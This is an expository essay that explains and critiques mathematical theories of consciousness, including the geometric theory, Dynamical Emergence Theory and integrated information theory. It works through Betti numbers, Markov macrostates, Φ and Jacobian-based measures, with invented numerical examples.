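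Cavities are easier to misread than loops. For example, six points at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 can produce a cavity even though they all lie in a plane. Between thresholds of √3 (about 1.73) and 2, each point is linked to all the others except the one opposite. These links are the edges of an octahedron, and filling in the triangles gives a hollow octahedron, so b2 is 1. The cavity disappears when the threshold reaches 2. A higher b2 at a single scale is therefore poor evidence that the activity itself surrounds an empty region.

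The method also takes a lot of computation, because a thousand movies contain about 166 million sets of three and far more sets of four. Analysts therefore often pick a smaller number of landmark points to link, and use the remaining points only to decide which landmarks to link. Fifty landmarks have 19,600 sets of three.

Without landmarks, b0, the number of pieces, would have started at the number of points and fallen to 1 as the threshold rose. In Fekete and colleagues' 2009 graph, which used landmarks, it stayed constant. They did not expect to find separate pieces. They reasoned that since one can smoothly transform any image or sound into any other, an activity space should be in one piece, and its structure should consist of loops and higher-dimensional holes. This fits the later claim that any experience can change gradually into any other. It also means that most of the evidence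 for structure has to come from b1 and b2.

Noise can hide that structure. Suppose each movie has 10,000 coordinates, each with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Two movies containing only noise will be about 141 units apart, and almost always between 138 and 144. So nearly all the links appear together as the threshold rises, and holes are unlikely to persist. If the underlying activity forms a ring of radius 10, movies from opposite sides of the ring will be about 143 units apart on average, and neighbours about 141, so the noise almost completely obscures the ring.

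Fekete and colleagues filtered each movie in space and time to make a ring visible in their own data. A ring is the natural shape for responses to edges at different angles, because rotating an edge by 180 degrees returns it to its original angle. To suppress spontaneous activity, they matched the spatial filter to the spacing of orientation domains and the temporal filter to the timing of the stimulus, which switched on and off. Orientation domains are patches of visual cortex whose cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. But the experimenters had to know what they were looking for to design these filters, and they discarded spontaneous activity that might also contribute to experience.

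### Representational capacity

Representational capacity combines the complexity of a system's trajectories, measured by the score, with the complexity of its trajectory space, measured by the Betti numbers of the level set.

Either kind of complexity can occur without the other. A screen of random static produces movies that are intricate, at least in the sense that they are hard to describe briefly. But the space of those movies is a uniform solid without holes, because the screen can produce any pattern as easily as any other. A system that repeats one simple cycle, starting at any point in it, has simple individual trajectories, but the space of those trajectories has a loop.

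Moyal and colleagues hold that neural activity is most complex somewhere between two extremes. If all the neurons fire together, the system has few distinct states. If all combinations of activity are equally likely, the activity is unpredictable, like static, but not complex, because nothing sets one combination apart from another. On this view, an increase in correlation can make activity more or less complex, depending on how correlated it already is.

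One objection is that uniform activity could still represent a great deal to a system with the right decoder, just as a recipient can read an encrypted message that looks like noise. Fekete and colleagues reply that the brain does not seem to rely on built-in decoders. They cite experiments in which researchers rerouted the optic nerve of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed orientation maps like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it. The incoming activity must have had enough structure for the auditory cortex to learn from it, even though evolution had not prepared that cortex for vision. This is good evidence that sensory activity is not like encrypted text, but cortex may still *learn* a decoder, and what the activity represents may depend partly on that decoder.

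When some trajectories are much rarer than others, Fekete and colleagues propose discarding those in sparsely populated regions before looking for holes. Otherwise, stray trajectories from occasional misfires in the brain would fill the holes. The Betti numbers then depend on the density below which trajectories are discarded.

There is also no obvious way to combine all these numbers into one measure of capacity. If one state's level set has five loops and one cavity, and another's has three loops and four cavities, the definition doesn't rank either state above the other. Even a ranking by loops alone could depend on scale, because one state could have more loops at small thresholds and the other more at large ones. This would not matter if every measure rose together, and the hypothesis about arousal is in effect that they do. But comparing a monkey with an octopus would require a rule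 for weighing loops against cavities.

### What changed with arousal

The 2007 poster compared activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, when the animals were anaesthetised, awake with their eyes covered, or awake and viewing visual stimuli. As arousal increased, activity became less random, more regular in space and time, and more correlated. The structure of the activity space also tended to become more complex. The function classified all the activity correctly, with "noticeable confidence margins" between the states.

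The 2009 paper reported the same pattern. Both the movies and the space of movies, as measured by persistent homology, became more complex with arousal. Fekete and colleagues presented the work as showing that their ideas were feasible and concluded only that the results "lend some support to the theory".

The perfect classification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters chose measures that differed between the labelled conditions, and a function built from them was bound to do well on the same recordings. With enough measures, some linear combination can separate a small set of movies according to almost any labelling, including a random one. The wide margins count against pure accident, but a claim of prediction requires a test on animals whose data were not used to build the function, and the poster mentions no such test.

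The homology result is less circular, because nobody fitted the function to produce holes. The procedure could have shown that the trajectory space was equally simple in every condition, or simpler in waking animals. But the level sets of a single function can differ in shape at different scores. For example, the level set of *x*² + *y*² is a point at zero and a circle at any positive value. Scrambling the labels, refitting the function and repeating the analysis many times would indicate how often the method alone produces differences of the observed size.

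It is also surprising that activity became more correlated as arousal increased, since in many forms of anaesthesia slow waves sweep across the cortex and make activity in large areas rise and fall together. The choice of drug may explain this. Fekete and colleagues note that ketamine's effects depend on the dose, and that it can produce anaesthesia without slow waves. If so, a function fitted to one drug and dose might fail on another, because high correlation would indicate wakefulness in one case and deep anaesthesia in the other. Researchers who agree that waking activity is more complex may also mean different things, either that it is more orderly or that it is less predictable. Lempel–Ziv complexity, a popular measure based on how far a signal can be compressed, is highest for random signals and usually falls under anaesthesia.

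Ketamine also raises a problem for the labels. People who have taken it often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences, so an unresponsive animal may still be experiencing something.

A more serious weakness is that the conditions differed in visual input as well as arousal, because animals watched a stimulus in one condition and had their eyes covered in another. The stimulus alone could make activity in visual cortex more regular and more correlated, because it drives many cells at once and at known times. It could also strengthen the signal relative to the noise, which would let holes persist longer even if the animal were no more alert.

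Moyal and colleagues later accepted the general point. They note that changing what someone sees can change the complexity of neural activity, and of the reported experience, without changing arousal. In EEG studies, for instance, responses often have more dimensions when the visual input is geometrically more complex. They therefore separate representational capacity, a property of the whole trajectory space, from the amount of experience a system has at a given time. On their revised account, the contrast between covered eyes and visual stimulation could reflect a difference in the amount of experience but not in capacity.

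Other researchers use topology because it may vary with the stimulus. Wildani and Sharpee, in *Persistent Homology for Characterizing Stimuli Response in the Primary Visual Cortex*, apply it to distinguishing responses to natural scenes from responses to artificial stimuli such as random noise. Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues (2026), in *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli*, study recordings of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. They build a shape from the activity at each frame and track which features survive from one frame to the next. Their method describes the topology of activity *during* a trajectory, while Fekete's treats each whole trajectory as one point and describes the topology of the collection of points. If such features depend on what an animal is watching, experimenters need to hold the input constant before attributing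 a difference in Betti numbers to arousal.

For that reason, the comparison between anaesthesia and covered eyes is more informative, at least if the anaesthetised animals received no visual stimulation. Some of the same researchers later made a similar comparison without using homology (Omer, Fekete and colleagues, 2018, *Dynamic Patterns of Spontaneous Ongoing Activity in the Visual Cortex*). They used dye imaging and electrical recordings to compare spontaneous activity in anaesthetised and awake monkeys. Travelling waves accompanied correlated activity in both states. In awake monkeys, patterns resembling orientation maps covered a smaller area at any one time, but over time they appeared across the whole primary visual cortex. The researchers took this to support the idea that ongoing activity contains many more representations, which switch rapidly.

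That picture fits the hypothesis fairly well, because a cortex in which small patches change independently can produce more distinct trajectories than one in which a single pattern spreads over a large area. But a larger repertoire does not have to contain more holes. If the patches varied in every possible combination, the trajectories would begin to fill the space uniformly, and its capacity on Fekete's measure would fall. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to analyze the shape of the repertoire.

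None of the conditions in the 2007 and 2009 work tested whether the function tracks experience rather than arousal. The labels described what the experimenters had done to the animals, and the animals gave no reports of what they experienced. Fekete and colleagues limited their discussion to a continuum from loss of consciousness through dreamless sleep and drowsiness to full alertness. This leaves out dreaming, in which experience occurs despite low arousal. A high score for dreaming sleep and a low one for dreamless sleep would suggest that the function was measuring something closer to experience. Later researchers have been able to ask people what they experienced.

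The recordings also covered only part of the visual cortex, whereas the theory attributes an experience to the whole brain. Activity in one area might lose structure when activity elsewhere does not. For example, the primary visual cortex could be quiet and disorganised in someone listening intently to music with their eyes closed, and a function fitted to that area alone might classify the listener as barely conscious.

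## From states of consciousness to particular experiences

A successful classifying function puts someone looking at a tomato and someone smelling coffee in the same level set, so it can't be used to tell what either person is experiencing. Fekete and Edelman tied particular experiences to clusters of trajectories, but left open which description of the dynamics captures the contents of experience. Dynamical Emergence Theory, which Moyal and colleagues developed from the geometric theory, places those contents in macrostates and identifies an experience with a path through the macrostates.

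### Inherence, Structure and Effectiveness

Inherence is the geometric theory's requirement that an experience, and the physical features that define it, be intrinsic to the system. Moyal and colleagues also use it to exclude digital computers. Structure is the requirement that experience have the same form as the system's macrostates and the transitions between them. Moyal and colleagues use "form" mainly to mean the distinctions a creature can make among qualia. If a painter can tell scarlet from crimson, her brain must have macrostates that differ accordingly.

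Effectiveness means that experiences have effects. A creature's macrostates must help to cause what happens next, and knowing them must help to predict it. Moyal and Edelman list this as a separate requirement, whereas the full theory derives it from the definition of structure as a pattern of dependence among the states of a system's elements over some interval. If later states depend on earlier ones, the earlier ones carry information about what follows. But a state can predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

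Moyal and colleagues claim that Inherence and Structure are sufficient as well as necessary for experience. On their view, any system whose macrostate transitions amount to "intrinsic discernment" has some degree of experience, which depends on how complex the structure is. They posit this without arguing for it, so the claim is only as plausible as its consequences, which depend on what counts as a macrostate.

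### Cells whose boundaries the dynamics preserve

A partition divides a state space into regions, called cells, that do not overlap and together cover it. Each cell is a possible macrostate, and the detailed states inside it are microstates. An analyst can draw the boundaries between cells anywhere, so Moyal and colleagues accept only partitions whose boundaries the system's dynamics preserve.

In one simple system, the state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the system subtracts 1. So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. An analyst could cut the range at 0.5 to make a left cell and a right cell. One step then stretches each cell over the whole range, so the edges of the cells land on the edges of the range. If the analyst cuts at 0.4 instead, the boundary moves to 0.8, which is inside the right cell.

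The misplaced cut makes the system harder to predict. Suppose the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. With the cut at 0.5, the chance of being in the left cell next is always one half, whatever the system did before. With the cut at 0.4, a system now in the right cell has a one-half chance of moving left if it has just come from the left cell, but only a one-quarter chance if it was already in the right one, so knowing only the current cell leaves out useful information. A partition has the Markov property when, once the current cell is known, the earlier cells add no information about the next one.

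The cut at 0.5 also loses no detail in the long run. Starting from 0.3, the system visits the cells left, right, left, left, right. Those five labels narrow the starting number to between 0.281 and 0.313, and each further label halves the range. In *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2018) call a partition "generating" when the infinite sequence of labels identifies a single detailed state. They define Markov partitions as generating partitions whose labels also have the Markov property. Moyal and colleagues allow macrostates to come from either kind. Atmanspacher and beim Graben warn that generating partitions are "notoriously difficult to find in practice", and that mathematicians know them explicitly for only a few systems.

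Moyal and colleagues say that some division into cells is necessary because there is a smallest difference between qualia that people can notice. This is hard to reconcile with Yoshimi's example of the four tones. If the first and last tones belong to different macrostates, a boundary must fall between two neighbours that the listener cannot tell apart. Division into cells also conflicts with the geometric theory, in which every experience has others infinitesimally different from it. Moyal and colleagues do call macrostates "quasi-discrete" and allow graded divisions, which might ease both problems, but blurred boundaries would make it harder to say exactly which experience someone is having.

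### Reading two macrostates off four states

In a brain, random influences and unmeasured activity make transitions uncertain, so an analyst has to work with probabilities. Here is an invented system with four states. Each row gives the chances of where the system goes next:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
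| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

When the system is in A or B, it has a 98 per cent chance of being in one of those two states at the next step. The same goes for C and D. The system therefore stays in one pair for 50 steps on average before switching to the other.

With thousands of states, nobody could spot the groups by eye, so analysts look for differences in probability that fade slowly. Suppose the system starts in A. After one step, A is more likely than B by 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22, and after two steps by only 0.22² ≈ 0.05. But the pair A and B is more likely than the pair C and D by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 after one step, by 0.92 after two, and still by 0.66 after ten. Which member of the pair the system started in soon makes almost no difference to where it is later, but which pair it started in matters for much longer.

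Such differences shrink by factors that are eigenvalues of the table. The table's four eigenvalues are 1, 0.96, 0.22 and 0.22. The eigenvalue 1 arises because the probabilities always add up to 1, and differences within each pair shrink by the factor 0.22. The pattern that goes with 0.96 gives A and B one sign and C and D the other, so the signs identify the two macrostates.

Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, give a rule for choosing the number of macrostates. They convert each eigenvalue λ into a timescale, −1/ln λ, and list the timescales from longest to shortest. They then find the largest ratio between consecutive timescales, leaving out the infinite timescale of the eigenvalue 1. In the invented system, the eigenvalue 0.96 gives a timescale of about 24.5 steps and 0.22 gives about 0.66, a ratio of about 37. Two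 eigenvalues, 1 and 0.96, come before this gap, so the system has two macrostates.

Suppose the system passes through A, B, B, A, C and D. Its macrostate is AB for four steps and then CD for two, and Dynamical Emergence Theory identifies the experience with this coarser path. Replacing an A with a B leaves the path unchanged, as Yoshimi's point about the single neuron requires. AB is also a better candidate than the exact state for the cause of a later switch to CD, because the chance of that switch is 0.02 from either A or B.

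If AB were the experience of red and CD the experience of green, however, the table would not show which was which, because exchanging the two pairs leaves every probability the same. To identify an experience from structure alone, a theorist needs a structure asymmetric enough that each experience has a position no other could occupy. The structure of human experience may be asymmetric enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

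### Whether the partition is unique

Grouping A with C and B with D also gives the Markov property, so the property alone does not single out AB and CD. The chance of being in A or C next is 0.61 from A or C, and 0.39 from B or D. Once the current group is known, earlier groups add no information about the next one. Unlike with AB and CD, the system switches between these groups in about two of every five steps.

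Metastability, the tendency to stay in one condition for a long time and then switch abruptly, favours AB and CD. Moyal and colleagues think that the waking brain often behaves this way, but they say only that metastability *may* characterise macrostates. Without a firmer rule, the invented system could have two different experiences at once, one for each grouping. Fekete and Edelman raised the same problem for circuits that can be read as computing either AND or OR.

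Moyal and colleagues cite Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* to support the claim that macrostates are not merely relative to an observer. Shalizi and Moore start with the partition given by whatever an observer can measure and refine it until it has the Markov property. They prove that there is a unique coarsest refinement of this kind, but only for a given set of measurements. If one observer's instrument distinguished AB from CD and another's distinguished AC from BD, each observer would stop at the partition they started with. Shalizi and Moore therefore describe macrostates as both objective and subjective. Atmanspacher (2016) goes further in *On Macrostates in Complex Multi-Scale Systems*, arguing that nobody can specify the right stability conditions without first choosing a context at the higher level. If he is right, a theorist needs some idea of the mental states before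 looking for their neural counterparts, and it is doubtful that the partition can meet the requirement of Inherence.

Moyal and Edelman propose deriving candidate macrostates from EEG, brain scans and implanted electrodes, and ranking them by how well they predict what follows. They expect the most predictive candidates to look alike whatever the source of the signal. Such agreement would show that the choice of instrument matters less than the invented example suggests, though it would not prove that the macrostates are intrinsic.

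Many readers will find the consequences of the sufficiency claim hard to accept. Moyal and Edelman deny that a gas in a container has experiences, because its trajectory space has no interesting structure. Yet Shalizi and Moore use an ideal gas near equilibrium as an obvious example of Markovian macrostates, defined by pressure, volume and temperature. A defender could answer that such a gas barely leaves one macrostate, so it discerns nothing. That answer does not cover large molecules that hold one shape for a while and then flip to another. The algorithm that Allefeld and colleagues used to find macrostates in EEG came from research on such molecules. Moyal and colleagues could accept that such a molecule has a minute amount of experience, or explain what intrinsic discernment requires beyond stable macrostates and transitions.

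### Three measures of experience

Moyal and colleagues define three measures, each relative to an interval of time:

| Measure | What it describes | Basis of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Representational capacity | How rich the system's experience can be | The shape of the whole trajectory space, through the level sets of the state indicator function |
| Amount of experience | How rich its experience is now | The shape of the current trajectory through the detailed states |
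| Nature of experience | What its experience is like | The macrostates, how alike they are, and the order and length of visits to them |

The concept of representational capacity comes from Fekete. Capacity sets an upper limit on the amount of experience, which is measured separately. This separate measure lets richness vary within one state of consciousness, which the geometric theory did not allow. Someone awake has the same capacity at a carnival as in front of a blank wall, but a greater amount of experience at the carnival.

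Estimating the amount of experience requires the shape of a single trajectory, but a recording captures only a few of the brain's variables. Moyal and colleagues appeal to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which shows that under certain conditions one variable's history is enough to recover the shape of the whole system's dynamics. Suppose a measured variable repeats the values 0, 1, 0, −1. Plotting each value against the one before gives the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are the corners of a square. Linking neighbouring corners gives a loop, revealing a cycle that the single variable did not display directly.

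It is uncertain whether the method works for a brain. Moyal and colleagues add the condition that it must scale up from toy examples. Allefeld and colleagues rejected it for their EEG data, partly because earlier attempts to find simple nonlinear structure in EEG had had little success. They also noted that their recording already had many channels, so adding delayed copies would have made the data even more unwieldy.

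Two structures, rather than a single number, describe the nature of experience. The first is a tree of similarities, like the nested clusters of the geometric theory. The second is a graph with an arrow for each transition between macrostates and a number for how long the system stays in each macrostate, since seeing a red dot for 500 milliseconds differs from seeing it for 600. Two people with the same representational capacity and amount of experience could still differ in the nature of their experiences, and this is the measure that is supposed to distinguish the experience of the tomato from that of the coffee.

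Macrostates can also form levels, which fits the tree. Allefeld and colleagues simulated a system with four resting points and random disturbances that were stronger in one direction than the other. The largest ratio of timescales, 5.02, indicated four macrostates, but a ratio of 4.55 also supported two, each combining two of the four. Moyal and colleagues accept that several levels of description can be valid at once, and see this as an advantage over having to find the one correct grain. Their view leaves open how the levels combine into one experience, since seeing crimson does not seem to be a separate experience from seeing red.

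The partition depends on the probability of every transition, including those that are not occurring, so the device that blocks unused trajectories poses the same difficulty for Dynamical Emergence Theory as for the geometric theory.

### Macrostates in an epileptic patient's EEG

Allefeld and colleagues applied their method to a recording from one patient with petit-mal epilepsy, a condition that causes frequent seizures lasting several seconds, during which the patient stops responding. The recording therefore contained many switches between two clearly different conditions, mentally present and mentally absent. It came from 19 electrodes and lasted 89 minutes, of which 71 were usable. At 250 samples a second, the usable minutes gave just over a million points in a space with 19 axes.

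They first divided the cloud of points in half across the direction in which it was most spread out, did the same to each half, and continued until they had 32,768 cells with 32 or 33 points in each. Then they counted how often the activity moved from one cell to another. They counted each move in both directions, because the tendency to remain in a region does not depend on which way time runs, and symmetrical counts simplify the mathematics. They calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting table of probabilities and grouped the cells, as in the four-state example.

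The first attempt produced three macrostates instead of two, with a timescale ratio of only 2.15. One macrostate covered normal activity and contained about 99 per cent of the points. During seizures, the patient's EEG jumped rapidly among all three, following the spikes and waves. The method was detecting individual swings of the EEG rather than the lasting condition behind them.

Allefeld and colleagues therefore described the data differently. Over a short period, an EEG trajectory roughly follows an ellipse whose shape and direction change slowly. They replaced each original point with the ellipse's longer half-axis, which gives the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation. This time the method found two macrostates, with a ratio of 4.23. One matched normal EEG, and the other matched the seizures apart from short relapses.

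The result is encouraging because the algorithm received no labels showing when the seizures happened. But the researchers expected two states, and they revised the description when the first version did not produce them. They also checked the macrostates against seizure activity visible in the EEG, but report no separate test of whether the patient was responsive at those moments. When they set all the half-axes to the same length, so that only direction mattered, the best ratio fell to 1.21 and no clear set of macrostates emerged, though two of the groups still occurred mainly during seizures. The clear division therefore depended largely on the strength of the oscillation, and a simple threshold on the size of the EEG waves might have worked nearly as well.

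More importantly for Dynamical Emergence Theory, the study distinguished states of consciousness but not their contents. The larger macrostate contained 98 per cent of the data, so nearly everything the patient saw, heard and thought over almost 70 minutes fell into a single group. Atmanspacher and beim Graben expect contents to need a much finer partition, with a large table of transition probabilities that lets the system eventually get from any state to any other. The 71 minutes of EEG might not be enough to estimate so many more probabilities.

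### Predictions about particular experiences

Moyal and colleagues propose testing several predictions. Representational capacity and the amount of experience should both rise with arousal and distinguish rest from looking at a plain field of colour. Only the amount of experience should keep rising as pictures become more complex. Changing only the colour or angle of a bar should change the nature of the experience, often without changing the amount.

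Their most direct prediction about content is that people's ratings of how alike two stimuli look should closely match the distance between the corresponding neural responses. The match should also hold for whole sets of stimuli. If an experimenter designs shapes that vary in two ways, like positions on a grid, the neural measure should reproduce the grid.

In binocular rivalry, researchers show a different image to each eye, and the viewer sees first one and then the other, although neither image changes. Moyal and colleagues suggest comparing the amount and nature of experience when the viewer is aware of an image and when it is suppressed. If the two images are equally complex, though, the amount need not change, because one rich percept replaces another. To avoid this problem, Moyal and Edelman suggest slowly raising and then lowering the contrast of a faint image. People may see the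 image at a given contrast on the way down but not on the way up, so the same stimulus would occur with and without awareness. In both kinds of experiment, Moyal and Edelman expect macrostates to track awareness better than the activity of individual neurons does.

These were proposals for future work, and no published study appears to have tested them. Later research on organisation at several scales, such as *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, concerns global states of consciousness and does not show whether macrostates match the contents of consciousness.

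A test of the similarity prediction would have to avoid circularity. Moyal and colleagues do not fix a formula for the distance between experiences in advance, but propose choosing one by how well it reproduces people's similarity ratings. If researchers try enough formulas, one will probably fit the ratings even if the theory is false. They would need to choose the formula using, say, one set of colours, and then use it to predict how new viewers rate other colours.

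## The view that causal structure, not activity, fixes experience

The geometric theory and Dynamical Emergence Theory both start from activity and use the rest of the dynamics to give it structure. Integrated information theory starts from the mechanism, which is the connections among a system's elements and the rule by which each element responds to its inputs. Activity matters only because it determines which state the mechanism is in. On this view, a complete recording of what a brain did on one occasion would not be enough to determine what the person experienced.

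Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) argue in *Qualia* that a spike has meaning only through the difference it makes within the whole mechanism. If a neuron fires whenever someone sees red, a neuroscientist can label it the red neuron, but they point out that the cells it connects to have no access to the label. Each of those cells may have 10,000 input lines, and a spike on one of them is the same kind of event whatever caused it. Balduzzi and Tononi also imagine a device in which each element copies the state of one neuron in a human brain, but the elements aren't connected to each other. Its activity would match the brain's exactly, but under their theory, it would experience nothing because none of its elements affects any other.

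### What a photodiode rules out

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a screen that switches on and off, and both respond differently to light and dark. But when the person sees light, her brain rules out every other picture she might have seen, while the photodiode rules out only one alternative.

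Balduzzi and Tononi treat the photodiode as two elements, a sensor and a detector that copies the sensor's previous state. Each is on (1) or off (0). If the detector is on now, the sensor must have been on a moment ago, but the detector itself could have been either on or off:

| Previous state (sensor, detector) | Probability before considering the mechanism | Probability given that the detector is on now |
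|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | ¼ | ½ |

The mechanism has halved the number of possible pasts, which is 1 bit of information. The general formula sums *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all states, where *q* is the probability in the middle column and *p* is the probability in the right column.

Each column of probabilities gives the coordinates of a point in what Balduzzi and Tononi call qualia space. This space has one axis for each possible state of the whole system, unlike an ordinary state space, so a system of *n* on-off elements needs 2ⁿ axes, and the photodiode needs four. An arrow from the point (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) to the point (0, 0, ½, ½) represents the effect of the photodiode's mechanism. That arrow is the photodiode's entire quale, the shape that the theory identifies with an experience.

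A system with more connections has a more complex shape. To construct the shape, the analyst takes each set of connections in turn, replaces the others with noise, and calculates which previous states the chosen set makes likely. Each set yields a point, and arrows between the points show what each added connection contributes. In one of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples, four elements with nine connections produce a quale with 399 points in 16 dimensions.

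Two connections can jointly specify something that neither specifies alone. An AND gate fires only if both its inputs have just fired. If the gate is silent, each connection considered by itself gives a two-thirds probability that its input was silent. Multiplying the probabilities for the two inputs leaves a one-in-nine chance that both fired, although the gate's silence rules that out. The multiplied probabilities differ from the true ones by about 0.25 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi call this entanglement, and they count "not both" as a concept in its own right.

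Integrated information, written Φ (phi), comes from a similar comparison for the whole system. The analyst finds the division into parts that loses the least information, treats signals between the parts as noise, and measures how much the whole specifies beyond what the parts specify separately. On this view, Φ measures how much experience there is, and the shape determines what the experience is like.

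### One trajectory, two verdicts

Two hypothetical systems show why identical activity need not mean identical experience. Each has two units. In the first system, each unit copies the other's previous state, while in the second, each unit keeps its own. If all the units start on, they stay on indefinitely, so the two systems have the same trajectory though their causal structures differ.

In both pairs, the present state (1, 1) implies that the previous state was also (1, 1), which picks out one possibility in four and so provides 2 bits of information. Cutting the connections between the cross-copying units leaves neither with any information about its own past, so all 2 bits depend on the whole and Φ is 2. The same cut makes no difference to the self-copying pair, because each unit supplies 1 bit on its own, so Φ is 0. According to the theory, the cross-copying pair therefore has a joint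 experience and the self-copying pair does not. Balduzzi and Tononi also describe two systems of three elements that are in the same state and have the same Φ but generate different shapes, and so would have different experiences in equal amounts.

A theory based only on the trajectory would have to treat the invented pairs alike. The geometric theory can treat them differently because their trajectory spaces can differ. If one unit in each pair starts on and the other off, the cross-copying units swap states at every step, while the self-copying units keep theirs.

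The disagreement with the geometric theory returns if normal conditions never put the two units in different states. Each pair then has only two possible trajectories, always on and always off, so the trajectory spaces are identical. Φ is still 2 for one pair and 0 for the other, because integrated information theory defines Φ over every logically possible state, including those that never occur. Fekete and colleagues object that the laws of physics and the mechanism itself exclude some states, and that the usual pattern of inputs makes others more or less likely. A defender of integrated information theory could correctly reply that the wires run to different places in the two pairs, even if nothing ever reveals the difference. But this does not explain why a difference that never affects what either pair does should affect what it experiences.

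Fekete and colleagues also worry that Φ is defined for a system in a single state, so its definition does not guarantee continuity over time. The part of the brain with the highest Φ might lie mostly in visual areas while someone watches a film, then in non-overlapping frontal and temporal areas while she discusses it. It would then be hard to say that the same subject did both. Nobody can check whether this happens, because Φ can be calculated exactly only for systems of up to about a dozen elements.

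### Silent neurons

On Balduzzi and Tononi's account, a silent element contributes to experience because its silence rules out the past events that would have made it fire. In their example, a four-element system specifies 4 bits of information about its past when one element fires, and 1.2 bits when all four are silent. A brain in which no neuron fired could therefore have an experience, as long as its neurons could still fire. Balduzzi and Tononi tentatively suggest that some meditators approach such a state and are fully conscious of nothing in particular.

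But disabling one of the four silent elements, by replacing its signals with noise, shrinks the quale greatly even though the firing pattern stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that disabling neurons that were already silent would change what a person experiences.

According to the geometric theory, inactive units do not shape experience, but the theory similarly implies that disabling an inactive neuron would change experience, because this removes every trajectory in which that neuron would have fired. A theory of single trajectories predicts no change. Asking the person would not show which theory is right, because her report would be the same either way, as with the device that blocks unused trajectories.

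### A map from systems to experiences

Later versions of the theory require a mechanism to constrain the system's future as well as its past. The 2014 version, IIT 3.0, calculates how much the mechanism constrains each and keeps the smaller amount. Strictly feed-forward systems, in which no signal returns to its source, therefore have no integrated information. The photodiode loses its 1 bit because the detector sends nothing back to the sensor. The cross-copying pair still has integrated information because each unit affects the other. The current version, IIT 4.0, which Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023, introduces a new measure of information and describes an experience as a structure of distinctions and the relations among them.

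Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, separate the general form of the theory from the details of version 3.0. They treat the theory as a map, 𝔼, that first assigns to each physical system *S* a space of possible experiences, 𝔼(*S*). It then assigns to each state *s* of that system a point in the space, 𝔼(*S*, *s*), which is the experience the system has in that state. Every experience has an intensity that can be scaled up or down, and any two experiences have a distance between them. Φ is the intensity of the actual experience, and the quality of that experience is what remains after scaling it to a standard intensity.

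To find 𝔼(*S*, *s*), the analyst works through the system part by part:

1. Choose one part of the system, and calculate what its present state implies about the past and future of each part it might constrain.
2. Repeat the calculation after cutting the connections in every possible way. The smallest distance between the uncut result and a cut one measures how integrated that constraint is.
3. Keep the past and the future that the chosen part constrains in the most integrated way. Together they form its concept.
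4. Collect the concepts of all the parts, and test the whole collection against cuts in the same way. The subsystem whose collection is most integrated is the one that has the experience.

Yoshimi's function *f* takes only a brain state as input, whereas Kleiner and Tull's map takes both the state and the system. This difference hardly matters for one brain with fixed wiring, but it does when comparing two brains, or one brain before and after an injury, because Kleiner and Tull's map can then assign different experiences to the same firing pattern.

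In its treatment of time, however, integrated information theory is closer to Yoshimi's view than to Fekete and Edelman's, because it assigns an experience to each state rather than to a trajectory. A state in this theory can last longer than an instant, though. Tononi expects Φ in the brain to peak when calculated from effects over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, because one half of the brain cannot influence the other within a tenth of a millisecond. The theory may therefore apply in practice to stretches of activity about as long as Fekete and Edelman's shorter trajectories.

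### Sensitivity to small changes

In *Differential Functionalism*, Balduzzi (2026) proposes another way to tie experience to causal structure, based on the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a system would respond to a small change in each input. If raising an input by 0.01 raises an output by 0.02, the entry is 2. The table describes only small departures from the system's actual state, so it is far easier to calculate than Φ, which requires a search through all possible states and divisions of the system.

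Balduzzi hypothesizes that experience registers differences to the extent that they have effects, and extends as far as interactions connect the parts of a system. He measures the first with **transparency**, the effective number of independent changes that get through the system. Transparency is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …), where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the table's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks independent directions of change. He measures the second with **integrity**, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how hard the system is to split. To calculate it, he ignores the signs of the table's entries, rescales the table so that its largest singular value is 1, and subtracts the second-largest singular value from 1.

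Here are three invented systems, each with two inputs and two outputs:

| How the outputs respond | Sensitivities of each output | Transparency | Integrity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own input | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow the sum of the inputs | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One follows the sum, the other the difference | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

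In the top row, two independent changes reach the output but never interact. In the middle row, the inputs interact, but only their sum reaches the output. In the bottom row, both changes reach the output and are mixed. Balduzzi calls the product "integral rank", and provisionally treats a system as a candidate subject of experience when adding or removing a part would not increase its integral rank.

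Balduzzi tested these measures on pairs of small artificial neural networks. He trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits, then fed some of each network's activity into the other. By this measure, across ten pairs and ten images, the networks stayed separate in all 100 cases when the coupling strength was 1 or less, and merged in 96 when it was 2. They never merged if only one network influenced the other. Two unconnected networks that receive the same image have overlapping sensitivities to it, even though changing the connections in one does not affect the other. Balduzzi takes this to mean that two people looking at the same tree could have overlapping experiences without becoming one subject, whereas integrated information theory does not allow experiences to overlap.

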